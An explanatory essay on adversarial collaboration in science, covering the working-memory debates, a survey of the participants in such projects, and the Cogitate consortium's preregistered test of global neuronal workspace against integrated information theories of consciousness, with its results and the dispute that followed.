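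All three camps took part in the new experiments. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four that measured how much memory and processing suffer when people do both at once. *How Do Scientific Views Change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole programme, which also examined how ageing affects performance on these tasks. The researchers preregistered their predictions, methods and analyses, and two laboratories ran each study at the same time.

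None of this made the senior researchers switch sides. Cowan and colleagues argue that adversarial collaborations usually don't, but that they do force researchers to revise their theories. Each camp has to account for the same growing body of results, which it has already accepted as valid, and the revised theories come to resemble one another. Researchers outside the dispute gain findings that all three camps trust, even if the camps interpret them differently. This is the participants' own assessment. A theory that its defenders adjust after every unwelcome result may instead survive because it no longer rules anything out, so the adjustment counts as progress only if the new version makes predictions that could fail.

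*The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a review by defenders of that model, credits the project with making researchers study their rivals' models closely enough to identify the key differences and agree on tests. It also argues that most theories of working memory share the model's core features and differ mainly in detail and emphasis. If so, few experiments could refute one theory without also refuting the others.

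Logie gives two reasons why such debates last. Some theories answer different questions and so do not contradict each other. People also use different strategies for the same task. One participant may silently repeat the letters while another pictures them, and one person may do both on different occasions. An average across participants may not describe any individual's memory, and researchers who treat the differences as noise can end up arguing over a pattern that their own method created. The adversaries in the income dispute also had to look beyond an average to explain their conflicting results.

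### What participants say

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, all at the University of Pennsylvania, identified 18 such projects, including the goal-setting study of 1988, the Linda experiments and the working-memory programme. They contacted 87 scholars to ask how their projects had gone, and 29 scholars from 13 projects took part in the study. Most had been adversaries and three had been arbiters. One had joined a project because of a bet with a colleague, another had accepted the invitation as an alternative to a critical comment on a published paper, and some hoped that a joint article would be easier to publish.

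About 34% of participants reported that they or their adversary had changed their minds, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Many of the complicated answers described learning when each side's idea holds, without either side winning. One participant said that people don't seem to change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

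No participant thought the results favoured the opponent. Those who reported a change said either that both sides' views had shifted about equally or that the other side had come closer to their own view, and five complained that their adversary had not shifted far enough. Some projects may have had no clear winner, and an arbiter of several projects thought the results so far had not justified a complete change of mind. But it is hard to believe that the evidence never favoured a participant's opponent. Isch and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one prefers, may persist despite these controls, or that participants whose theories did badly were less willing to answer.

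Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to agree on definitions and methods beforehand. Most also thought the result was better than their other published work, and none thought it was worse. Personal conflict was rare and usually minor. Of the 29 participants, 27 would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions, such as having the right partner. One would not, and one had retired and did not answer the question.

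These figures almost certainly make the method look more successful than it is, because everyone who replied had finished a joint project or nearly finished one. The researchers found one project whose members gave up on a joint article and published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Other failures probably never became public. The researchers also relied on what people remembered and chose to say, and did not record anyone's beliefs before and after the work. With only 13 projects, a few unhappy teams could have changed the percentages considerably.

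The arbiters' accounts help explain the lack of open conflict. They paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side in separate email threads and chased busy people about deadlines. One chose not to learn which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results. Because the arbiters watched both sides argue over the design, they could also see what each team would have done alone, and how the two teams could have reached confident and opposite results. Several participants came away with less trust in their field's published experiments. One of them suspected that researchers often design such experiments to support an argument.

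### Should journals organise them?

Most of these collaborations began by chance. In 2003 Kahneman proposed that journal editors require critics and the researchers they criticise to make "a good-faith effort to explore differences constructively". Clark and Tetlock have since founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania. It has brought together dozens of academics, according to Penn Today's *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together*. In a 2024 article, Stephen Ceci, Clark, Lee Jussim and Wendy Williams listed 60 debates in the behavioural sciences that would benefit from an adversarial collaboration.

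Isch and colleagues want journals or other organisations to look for conflicting findings and assemble the teams themselves. Clark wants publishers, employers and funders to reward scholars who join adversarial collaborations after publishing a conclusion that contradicts someone else's. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) similarly argues that data sharing and other open-science practices alone cannot fully deal with contradictory findings, and that adversarial collaboration must be more widely adopted to be effective.

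Adversarial collaborations take longer than ordinary studies, and their conclusions tend to be cautious, whereas journals favor striking ones. Isch and colleagues therefore suggest combining them with registered reports, but still regard them as a tool for selected disputes. In a quicker version, a critic and the original authors write a joint commentary setting out where they agree and where they still differ. An editor could request this without anyone running a new experiment.

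Temperament may be harder to deal with. Clark and Christopher Ferguson debated the proposals in *Adversarial Collaborations*, an exchange that Jussim published on his blog. Ferguson, a psychologist who has taken part in a few such projects, agreed with the aim but thought they worked best between people who like each other and don't mind being wrong. He said that scholars in some fields have spent years trying to destroy one another and will not volunteer for several more years of stress together. He compared the appeal for cultural change to "arguing humans should stop fighting wars", and he was uneasy about forcing anyone to take part. Political and moral disputes are harder still, because a scholar who thinks the other side's position is harmful may see cooperation as helping it.

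Jussim's own experience fits Ferguson's description. In the 2000s the psychologist R. R. McCrae, whose team had found national stereotypes to be entirely inaccurate, invited Jussim, who had found many other stereotypes to be accurate, to work with him. Two of their three papers found that stereotypes about age and sex were highly accurate, and the third confirmed McCrae's result for nationality. Jussim took the invitation as a sign that the two would get on, but an editor who assigns the partners cannot count on their getting on. He also thinks ordinary criticism remains necessary because some errors are conceptual. His example is a paper that classed Stalin and Castro as conservatives because they tried to hold on to power once they had it. He sees no experiment that could settle this dispute over a definition.

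One survey participant disliked the format's implication that every question has exactly two sides. The working-memory project had three, so the format allows more, but the objection still applies to any dispute in which none of the collaborators holds the most likely answer. An editor who picks two opponents may also make a marginal position look like an equal side in an active debate.

The theories that most need a hard test may never get one. No participant in the survey reported that their theory alone had turned out wrong, and Isch and colleagues suspect that scholars who doubt their own theories may be especially reluctant to join. They suggest that organisers invite a theory's less prominent supporters when its main proponents refuse. These supporters could help design a fair test, but could not concede anything on the main proponents' behalf. Even Kahneman could not commit Deaton,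 his co-author on the 2010 study, to the new reading of it.

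## Testing two theories of consciousness: the design and the results

In March 2018, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness met in Seattle with researchers who favoured neither, to plan a joint test. The main proponents of both theories agreed to take part, which is not guaranteed in such projects. The work involved a dozen laboratories on three continents, took seven years and produced a main article with 41 authors.

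Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain or see a rainbow. Neuroscientists have several theories of how it relates to brain activity, and for decades each theory's supporters mostly ran their own experiments. Whether a study supported a theory often depended on the methods the researchers chose, a sign of confirmation bias. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) planned two joint experiments in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results of the first in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

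### The two theories

Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France in Paris is the leading proponent of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). According to GNWT, many local brain circuits process information at the same time, without the person being aware of it. Information becomes conscious when it enters a network of neurons whose long connections link the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with parietal areas and specialised sensory areas. If the signal is strong enough and the network isn't occupied with something else, its activity surges about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears. Proponents call this surge ignition. The network then amplifies the information and shares it across the brain, and this sharing is what we experience as being conscious of something.

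Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed integrated information theory (IIT), which starts from experience rather than from the brain. Its proponents hold that every experience has five properties: it exists for the person who has it, it has a structure, it is specific, it is a unified whole, and it has definite limits. They argue that for a physical system to have matching properties, its parts must affect one another so thoroughly that its network of causes and effects can't be reduced to those of the separate parts. A quantity called phi (Φ) measures this irreducibility. If two halves of a system never influence each other, dividing them loses nothing, so phi for the whole is zero.

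Under IIT, the amount of consciousness corresponds to phi, and the form of the causal network determines what the experience is like. Seeing a face is therefore a particular causal structure. IIT does not require other parts of the brain to receive information about the face, but GNWT does.

### Why the test was about brain regions

Neither of these central ideas is easy to test directly. To calculate phi for a piece of brain, researchers would have to know how it responds to every possible change in its state. Even 100 units that can only be on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states.

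But proponents of both theories also make claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, which researchers can test with existing scanners and electrodes. IIT's proponents think the system with the highest phi lies mainly in the posterior cortex, in a "hot zone" of parietal, occipital and temporal areas, partly because of how neurons there connect to one another. They do not think consciousness requires the prefrontal cortex, whereas GNWT's proponents consider it a central part of the workspace. GNWT's proponents also include some parietal and sensory areas in the workspace, but activity there would fit either theory, so the test compared the prefrontal cortex with the posterior cortex.

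This choice had two drawbacks. First, a proponent whose theory failed could give up the claim about location and keep the central idea. Melloni and colleagues themselves call IIT's location claim an "auxiliary prediction". Second, other theories make some of the same claims about location, so a result could count for or against them too. For example, according to some higher-order theories, the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what a person sees, so evidence against GNWT on this point is also evidence against them.

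### Who did what

The group became the Cogitate Consortium, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither theory, led it. Dehaene represented GNWT, while Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT. In the months after the Seattle meeting, the leaders worked with the proponents to find predictions on which the theories differed and to design experiments to test them. They piloted the experiments on more than 250 people.

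The consortium then preregistered the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and the interpretation of each possible outcome. Some negative results would count against a theory, while others would be less conclusive because the method might have been too weak. The parties also agreed how critical each prediction was to each theory. These agreements left less room for after-the-fact excuses like those Kahneman and Treisman had made to each other.

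The first preregistration left the details of the analysis open, because the researchers wanted to try out methods on real data. Choosing a method after seeing the results can bias a study, so they planned to develop the analysis on half the data and test it on the other half. In the end they used one third for development and two thirds for testing. They added the finished analysis to the preregistration before running it on the larger part, which nobody had yet examined. Ferrante and colleagues report only the results from this larger part, except for the recordings from electrodes inside the brain. The team did not split those recordings, because suitable patients are rare and the electrodes were in different places in each patient.

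Seven sites collected the data: Yale, the Donders Institute in Nijmegen, Birmingham, Peking University, New York University, Harvard and Wisconsin. Ferrante and colleagues write that they kept the theories' proponents out of data collection and analysis. The separation looks slightly less complete in the detailed list of contributions in ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a page on the consortium's website with the same title as the article. Boly was also the principal investigator at Wisconsin, and she advised on methods. Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, who later helped to write the proponents' responses to the results, advised on methods too. But two other researchers collected the Wisconsin recordings, and the list does not name Boly or Panagiotaropoulos among the people who analysed data.

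The article followed the advice in the 2001 protocol by Kahneman, Hertwig and Mellers. The neutral researchers reported the results and judged them against the agreed criteria, and each camp added its own interpretation, which differed from the neutral researchers'.

### The task and the participants

Participants looked at the centre of a screen while images appeared one at a time. Each image was a face, an object, a letter or a false font (an invented symbol that resembles a letter). Each kind had 20 examples, shown from the front, left or right, and each image stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

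Before each block of trials, the researchers told participants to respond whenever they saw one of two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. Other faces and objects were then relevant to the task, because participants had to check whether they were targets. Letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks the targets were a letter and a false font, so those categories became relevant and faces and objects became irrelevant. This let the researchers look for brain activity that accompanied seeing a face whether or not faces mattered to the task. Orientation was never relevant, because a target counted whichever way it faced. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had consciously seen the irrelevant images.

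The 256 participants all did the same task, but the researchers measured their brain activity in three ways.

- **Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), 120 people.** The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen. It locates activity well but is too slow to follow events within a second. The final analysis used 73 people.
- **Magnetoencephalography (MEG), 102 people.** Sensors around the head measure magnetic fields from the brain many times a second. Locating the source is harder, and a signal from one area can appear to come from another, which researchers call leakage. The final analysis used 65 people.
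- **Intracranial electroencephalography (iEEG), 34 people.** These were patients with severe epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted electrodes in their brains. The recordings are precise in both time and place, but cover only the spots where a patient happens to have electrodes. The consortium had planned to recruit 50 patients.

Most earlier experiments compared stimuli that people noticed with stimuli that they missed. But noticing something also triggers memory and decisions, and a researcher may mistake the brain activity behind these for consciousness. In this study, every image was clear and participants saw them all. A sceptic could object that the study therefore measured how the brain processes images, conscious or not. Ferrante and colleagues answer that they wanted to test the theories' predictions, not to find where consciousness resides. If the mechanism that a theory requires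 is missing while someone plainly sees a face, its proponents cannot blame a faint stimulus.

This answer works better for failed predictions than for successful ones, because activity that matches a prediction might still be visual processing that would have occurred without consciousness. The consortium's second experiment should help by using a video game to distract participants so that they miss some of the faces and objects in the background.

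### Where the brain holds the content of an experience

The first prediction was about which brain areas contain information about what a person sees. The researchers tested this by decoding, which means training a computer program to recognise patterns of brain activity. The program might learn how activity differs between faces and objects, then try to tell from new recordings which of the two the person was seeing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To rule out effects of the task, they trained the program on trials in which faces and objects were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials in which they were relevant, then did the reverse.

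If GNWT is right, the prefrontal cortex should contain this information, particularly between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after the image appears. Melloni and colleagues called this one of GNWT's most critical predictions. IIT's proponents expected decoding to work best in the posterior cortex and not to improve when the researchers added prefrontal data. The parties did not consider this prediction critical for IIT, which concerns the information a system has for itself, not what an outside observer can extract from it. A theory could pass only if the researchers decoded both category (faces against objects, or letters against false fonts) and orientation from its own region for at least one kind of image.

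Category decoding worked in both regions. With implanted electrodes, the program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy in the posterior cortex for about as long as the image was visible. In the prefrontal cortex, accuracy reached about 70%, and only between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the image appeared. With fMRI, accuracy was about 75% in posterior areas and 60% in a few prefrontal areas. MEG also detected the difference in both regions.

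The results for orientation distinguished the two theories. The program had to identify whether a face was turned left, right or forward, so chance accuracy was 33%. With data from the posterior cortex, it reached about 95% using implanted electrodes, 75% using MEG and 45% using fMRI. With data from the prefrontal cortex, it failed using implanted electrodes and fMRI. It reached 35% using MEG, slightly above chance, but signals leaking from posterior areas might explain that result. The orientation of letters and false fonts was also decodable only from the posterior cortex, and the orientation of objects was not decodable from either region.

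An ordinary significance test can fail to detect information but cannot show that it is absent, so the consortium also calculated Bayes factors, set up so that a high value favours absence. Researchers commonly treat a value above 3 as meaningful evidence and a value near 1 as uninformative. For face orientation in the prefrontal cortex, the implanted electrodes gave values between 5.1 and 8.7. In the fMRI data, between 34% and 55% of the small volumes into which the scanner divides the prefrontal cortex gave evidence of absence, 1% to 9% gave evidence of presence, and the rest were inconclusive.

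Ferrante and colleagues regard the failure to find orientation information in the prefrontal cortex as a key challenge to GNWT. Participants plainly saw which way each face pointed, so if the workspace broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, the prefrontal cortex should contain that information. The researchers suggest that the workspace may broadcast only part of an experience, such as the general category. The study did not record from single neurons, so the prefrontal cortex may still hold orientation information on a finer scale than the electrodes could register.

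Adding prefrontal data to posterior data did not improve decoding of category or orientation, and sometimes made it worse. IIT's proponents expected this, but it does not count against GNWT, because a workspace that only broadcasts information would not add any.

### How the brain maintains an experience

A person who looks at a picture for 1.5 seconds sees it the whole time. The theories differ over what the brain must do to sustain that experience.

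IIT identifies an experience with a physical structure, so that structure has to last as long as the experience does. Its proponents predicted that the posterior cortex would stay active, and keep its information about the image, until the image disappeared. GNWT's proponents predicted two brief bursts of activity in the prefrontal cortex, one when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. The workspace should ignite the second time because the blank screen that follows the image is a new experience. Between the bursts, temporary changes in the connections between neurons could store the information without much activity.

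The protocol was less definite about the burst at the end. In one passage Melloni and colleagues expected it as long as the person noticed the image disappear, but in the analysis plan they wrote that ignition would follow onset and "possibly also" offset. Under the preregistered criteria that Ferrante and colleagues describe, the absence of bursts at onset and offset would challenge GNWT, and the absence of sustained activity or of sustained information in the posterior cortex would challenge IIT. Each pattern had to appear for at least one feature of the image (category, identity or orientation).

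The main evidence came from electrodes in 31 patients. For each electrode, the researchers tested which statistical model best fitted its high-frequency activity, which rises when nearby neurons fire. In one model the activity lasted as long as the image, and in another there was a burst 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image disappeared.

Of the 657 electrodes in the posterior cortex, 194 responded to the images and 25 stayed active for as long as the image was there. Twelve of the 25 did so for every kind of image and were mostly in early visual areas. The other 13 preferred one category, usually faces. IIT therefore passed this part of the test, but sustained activity was unusual even where one would expect it under the theory. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces showed it, and most of the others responded only when the face first appeared.

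In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of bursts at onset and offset. The Bayes factor favoured a different model over GNWT's at all 655. The analysis was able to detect the pattern, since it did so at 10 electrodes in visual areas. When the researchers dropped the timing requirement, one prefrontal electrode showed bursts at both onset and offset, but they came after only 0.15 seconds, earlier than the theory allows.

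Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing offset burst as the most serious result for GNWT, and the evidence that the burst was missing is strong. The same electrodes responded clearly to the same images at onset, so a weak signal is an unlikely explanation. The word "possibly" in the protocol gives GNWT's supporters some grounds to defend the theory, but they would still have to explain how the workspace registers that an image has gone.

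The researchers also tracked how long information lasted by comparing the pattern of brain activity at each moment with the pattern at every other moment. In the posterior cortex, the difference between faces and objects persisted throughout a 1.5-second image. So did information about which object, letter or false font the person was seeing, though not about which face. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although participants still saw the face pointing the same way. IIT still passed because one lasting feature was enough, but its proponents have to explain how the brain maintains the experience of orientation. In the prefrontal cortex, the difference between faces and objects showed up only when the image appeared, and the researchers found no information about identity or orientation.

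The MEG data did not clearly support either theory. One analysis of slower brain rhythms showed the onset-and-offset pattern in a frontal area, the anterior cingulate cortex, but the result depended on the analysis settings and might have been leakage.

### Which areas synchronise

Both theories predict that brain areas work together, and both camps regarded this prediction as critical. GNWT's proponents expected the areas that specialise in faces or objects to synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appeared. IIT's proponents expected those areas to synchronise with the early visual areas V1 and V2, at the back of the brain, for as long as the person saw the image. They also expected this synchrony to occur in the gamma band, a range of fast rhythms closely tied to neurons firing.

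The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency. On each trial *j*, the researchers recorded θⱼ, the difference in phase between two areas at a given frequency and moment, which indicates how far one rhythm is ahead of the other. They then compared every pair of the *N* trials:

PPC = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ cos(θⱼ − θₖ), summed over all pairs of trials with j < k

If one rhythm is ahead by the same amount on every trial, each cosine is 1 and so is the PPC. If the lead varies at random, the cosines cancel out and the PPC is close to 0. The researchers calculated the PPC separately for faces and objects, because both theories predict that face areas will synchronise more strongly when a person sees a face.

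Neither theory passed the synchrony test. With implanted electrodes, the specialised areas synchronised with V1 and V2, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at frequencies below 25 hertz, well under the gamma band. Most of this synchrony came from both sets of areas reacting to the image when it appeared. The electrodes detected no synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period. In the MEG data, face areas synchronised with both V1/V2 and the prefrontal cortex, but again early and at low frequencies.

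The evidence of absence is weaker here than for the missing offset burst. The Bayes factors from the implanted electrodes ran from 1.15 to 4.9 for IIT's prediction and from 2.62 to 5.32 for GNWT's, so some of the data barely favoured either answer. IIT's prediction was also hard to test in these patients, who had only 12 electrodes in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but still consider the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, because the theory's proponents hold that a network's connections, along with its activity, determine what a person experiences. They also argue that no earlier study had tested the prediction under better conditions.

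Phase is difficult to measure in noisy recordings, so the researchers also ran an exploratory analysis of whether the strength of the signals in two areas rose and fell together. Signals in the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex did so in the gamma band, at the time that GNWT's proponents had predicted. Any such link between the specialised areas and V1/V2 was brief, contrary to IIT. In the fMRI data, the face area was more strongly connected with both V1/V2 and part of the prefrontal cortex when people saw faces. This fits both theories, but fMRI is too slow to show how long a connection lasts. The object area showed no such increase. The exploratory results favour GNWT, but they carry less weight than the preregistered test.

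The table sets the agreed predictions against what Ferrante and colleagues found.

| Prediction | Theory | Expected result | Critical for the theory? | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where content can be decoded | GNWT | Category and orientation in the prefrontal cortex | Yes | Category with all three methods; orientation only in MEG, barely above chance |
| | IIT | Best decoding in the posterior cortex, with no gain from prefrontal data | No | As predicted |
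| How the brain maintains content | GNWT | Prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Yes | Bursts at onset only; none of 655 electrodes showed the predicted pattern |
| | IIT | Posterior activity and information that last as long as the image | Yes | Sustained activity at 25 of 657 electrodes; category lasted, but face orientation did not |
| Which areas synchronise | GNWT | Brief synchrony between specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex | Yes | Not found with the preregistered measure; found with an exploratory one |
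| | IIT | Lasting gamma synchrony between specialised areas and V1/V2 | Yes | Not found with the preregistered measure; only brief links with an exploratory one |

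## What the consciousness test settled, and the dispute that followed

Each theory failed part of the agreed test. GNWT had predicted a second burst in the prefrontal cortex and IIT had predicted synchrony in the posterior cortex, but neither appeared. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### How each camp read the results

The consortium first announced its results in June 2023, almost two years before the article appeared, at an event in New York with rock music and a rap about consciousness. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* describes a chart that marked successful predictions in green and failed ones in red. IIT had more green, and the audience reacted as though it had won. Koch also conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998, that scientists would find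 the brain activity that goes with consciousness within 25 years.

Boly told the audience that the results corroborated IIT's overall claim that the posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary. IIT's proponents repeated this in the supplement to the 2025 article. The claim goes further than the data allow, because participants saw every image and nobody interfered with their prefrontal cortex. The recordings therefore show where the brain held information about an image, but not which areas consciousness requires. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out at the event that evidence placing consciousness in the back of the brain doesn't specifically support IIT, because other theories also place it there.

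The IIT camp gave three possible reasons for the missing synchrony. Only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas. The preregistered rule for choosing electrodes required each one to stay active in three separate periods while the image was visible, but the neutral researchers had loosened it to accept electrodes that became active in any one of them. The camp also suggested that gamma might be the wrong frequency range, since the electrodes had picked up synchrony in slower rhythms.

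The complaint about the electrodes is reasonable, though Ferrante and colleagues report that restricting the analysis to activated electrodes gave similar results. Other researchers can check this because the consortium has released its data. The suggestion about slower rhythms is weaker. IIT's proponents need synchrony that lasts as long as the experience, but synchrony at the slower rhythms faded within 0.75 seconds, even though the images in the analysis lasted 1 or 1.5 seconds.

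Dehaene was also pleased with the results. He was most interested in whether images irrelevant to the task would trigger activity in the frontal brain, and they had. He thought the second burst was missing because participants' minds had wandered, so their consciousness was no longer tied to the image. He also complained that the test had set a lower bar for IIT, whose mathematical core it did not examine.

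The workspace camp later published a reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*. It counts as successes both the burst after an image appears, which occurred whatever the image's duration or relevance, and the information found in part of the frontal cortex. It places the burst in a predicted window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, wider than the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds the consortium tested. It also quotes the consortium's summary as evidence for GNWT. The quotation mentions "sustained responses" but omits the words that follow, which place those responses in the occipital and lateral temporal cortex, at the back of the brain, where IIT's proponents had predicted them.

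The reply's main objection is stronger. An experiment that uses only visible images cannot compare conscious with unconscious processing, and GNWT's proponents regard that comparison as the central test of their theory. Before the results were known, Dehaene had preferred the other of the group's two experiments because it compares images that people notice with images that they miss. But he had also accepted the predictions for this experiment, and the ones his theory failed included two that the parties had classed as critical.

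### How a theory survives a failed prediction

Both camps defended their theories as the consortium had expected. Ferrante and colleagues took their approach from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists protect the core of a theory by revising the auxiliary assumptions around it. *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (Nautilus, 2025), an essay by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, connects this with the older Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that a single experiment can almost never refute a theory.

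A theory does not by itself predict what electrodes will record. IIT's core claim is that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects. To derive a prediction from this, its proponents had to assume that the structure lies mostly in the posterior cortex, that causal links between neurons show up as synchrony, that the synchrony is in the gamma range, and that the electrodes would pick it up. If the synchrony is missing, the core claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the result does not show which. IIT's proponents chose to doubt the assumptions about the frequency range and the electrodes.

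Lakatos considered such a revision legitimate if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. He called a series of theories that does this progressive. A series is degenerating if its supporters only explain away each failure after it happens. Telling the two apart takes time, which is one reason the consortium gave no verdict. It also means neither theory's core was at risk in the experiment. Seth calls that a pity, but thinks it was necessary to compare two such different theories at all.

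### The charge of pseudoscience

When the consortium submitted its article to *Nature*, the journal asked the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau to review it. According to The New York Times (2025), Lau objected in July 2023 that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each theory, and he doubted that the project tested the theories meaningfully. He posted his review online in August.

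Lau had a stake in a rival theory, though that does not make his objection wrong. He defends a higher-order theory, according to which a person is conscious of something only if the brain also represents its own perception of it. He had attended the 2018 meeting in Seattle, but the group could not find predictions that would distinguish his theory from GNWT, so a different adversarial collaboration took up his theory, with Lau and Block on opposite sides.

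In September 2023, Lau and others published an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, and 124 researchers signed it. They argued that if any system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be slightly conscious. They also argued that the experiment had not tested IIT's fundamental claims, and that researchers had a duty to protect the public from scientific misinformation.

The argument about plants is a reason to doubt that IIT is true, but a theory can have strange implications and still be scientific. The letter is correct that the experiment did not test IIT's fundamental claims, and the consortium says much the same. But the experiment did not test GNWT's core claims either, and the letter called only IIT pseudoscience.

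Critics of IIT have a stronger argument, called the unfolding argument. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026), a review of how researchers test theories of consciousness, summarises it. If a network has a high phi because its parts send signals back to one another, an engineer could in principle build a second network without such loops that responds to every input in exactly the same way. If the first network reports seeing red, so does the second. Under IIT, the two networks have different amounts of consciousness, but no experiment on their behaviour could tell them apart. On this argument, IIT is either false or cannot be tested through behaviour.

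Defenders of IIT reply that behaviour is not the only evidence, and that the argument contains a hidden premise about brain states. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think the difficulty extends beyond IIT, because researchers can check whether a system is conscious only through a theory or through what the system does and reports. They take no side on the charge of pseudoscience.

In March 2025 the critics set out their objections at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience*. Tononi and his colleagues answered that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact" and that the new article was attempted damage control. When the consortium's article appeared in April, the psychologist Joel Snyder, one of the critics, said that other theories could have made the same predictions, so the experiment was not a precise test of either theory. In June Snyder and four co-authors published a one-page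 comment in *Nature* titled *Adversarial collaborations: all theories must be subject to critical evaluation*.

Seth and the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín concluded that the charge of pseudoscience was unwarranted, but also criticised the defence that IIT's proponents had offered. That seems fair. IIT's proponents put three predictions on record and one of them failed, which is not how pseudoscience usually works. The critics can still say that the failure has had no consequences for the theory so far.

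The dispute followed no agreed procedure. The two camps had accepted the rules of the experiment, but the 124 signatories had not, and no arbiter oversaw their argument with IIT's proponents. It became the kind of exchange of critiques and replies that Kahneman had hoped adversarial collaboration would replace.

### Kahneman's warning

Kahneman advised the consortium's three leaders in the early stages. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, he warned them that proponents would keep their views even if the data clearly backed one side. In New York, Dehaene joked that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice, and he declined to admit defeat.

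In his Edge lecture, Kahneman explained where the "15 IQ point benefit" comes from. Before an experiment, a proponent reasons forward from the theory and struggles to think of the extra complication that would reconcile it with an unwelcome result. Once the result is known, it is much easier to work backwards to a slightly altered theory. Proponents who go back on a commitment therefore usually do so in good faith, believing that their only mistake was to think the experiment proved anything.

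Kahneman had seen the same thing in himself. When other researchers failed to replicate the studies behind a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not name any important opinion of his that had changed as a result.

He still thought such projects worthwhile. An adversary pushes for experiments that might count against a theory, which its own proponents seldom choose. All three of his own experimental collaborations had messy results, with wrong predictions on both sides, and he came to see this as a good outcome. He said that if neither side is likely to concede, it may be best for both to be wrong. The consciousness experiment ended similarly, with wrong predictions on both sides.

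Melloni replied to the warning in Lakatos's terms. Proponents may not change their minds, but their responses to a challenge make a theory progress or degenerate, and other scientists eventually abandon a degenerating theory. Seth also hopes that onlookers will change their minds, since they have less to lose by doing so. Lau, however, told the New York Times that he did not have the impression that the challenges had "done anything to the theories". Neither side was describing a measurement, but a survey of the field's beliefs before and after the results would show who is right.

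Monash Lens goes further and argues that stubborn proponents can be useful. Nobody knows which approach to consciousness is most likely to succeed, so a field benefits if some researchers keep working on each one despite bad results. This works only if the field as a whole can correct itself.

### Scoring a test by how far it moves belief

Ferrante and colleagues write that the field urgently needs a formal method for combining results that differ in importance and reliability. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023) had already proposed one in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*. They think adversarial collaboration has made little progress in neuroscience because researchers worry too much about whether a study can falsify a theory. They would instead treat each result as evidence that shifts belief by some amount, and add up these shifts over many studies.

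Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. If A and B are the only two theories under consideration, then:

P(A | result) = P(result | A) × P(A) / [P(result | A) × P(A) + P(result | B) × P(B)]

Here P(A) is how likely an observer thought A was before the experiment, and P(result | A) is how likely the result would be if A were true. Suppose the observer starts at even odds. If A's proponents give the result a 90% chance and B's proponents give it 30%, seeing it raises belief in A to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If the figures are 60% and 50%, belief in A rises only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or about 55%. The table also covers the case where the result does not appear.

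| Predictions | Chance of the result if A is true | Chance if B is true | Belief in A if the result appears | Belief in A if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Hedged | 0.6 | 0.5 | about 55% | about 44% |

The hedged test settles little whichever way it turns out, so the proponents of A neither risk nor gain much by hedging. An observer would need about six independent successes of that kind to change their view as much as one successful confident prediction would.

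Observers who start from different beliefs can still agree on how strongly a result supports a theory. Someone who gave A only a 10% chance would move to 25% after the confident prediction succeeded. In both cases the odds in favour of A triple.

The arithmetic also shows that how much the missing prefrontal burst counts against GNWT depends on how likely each side had thought the burst was. If GNWT's proponents had given it a 90% chance and their rivals 30%, its absence would reduce an observer's belief in GNWT from 50% to 12.5%. At 60% and 50%, belief would fall only to 44%. These probabilities are invented, because the parties recorded which predictions were critical but not how likely they thought each one was. The protocol's hedge, "possibly also", could fit either pair of probabilities.

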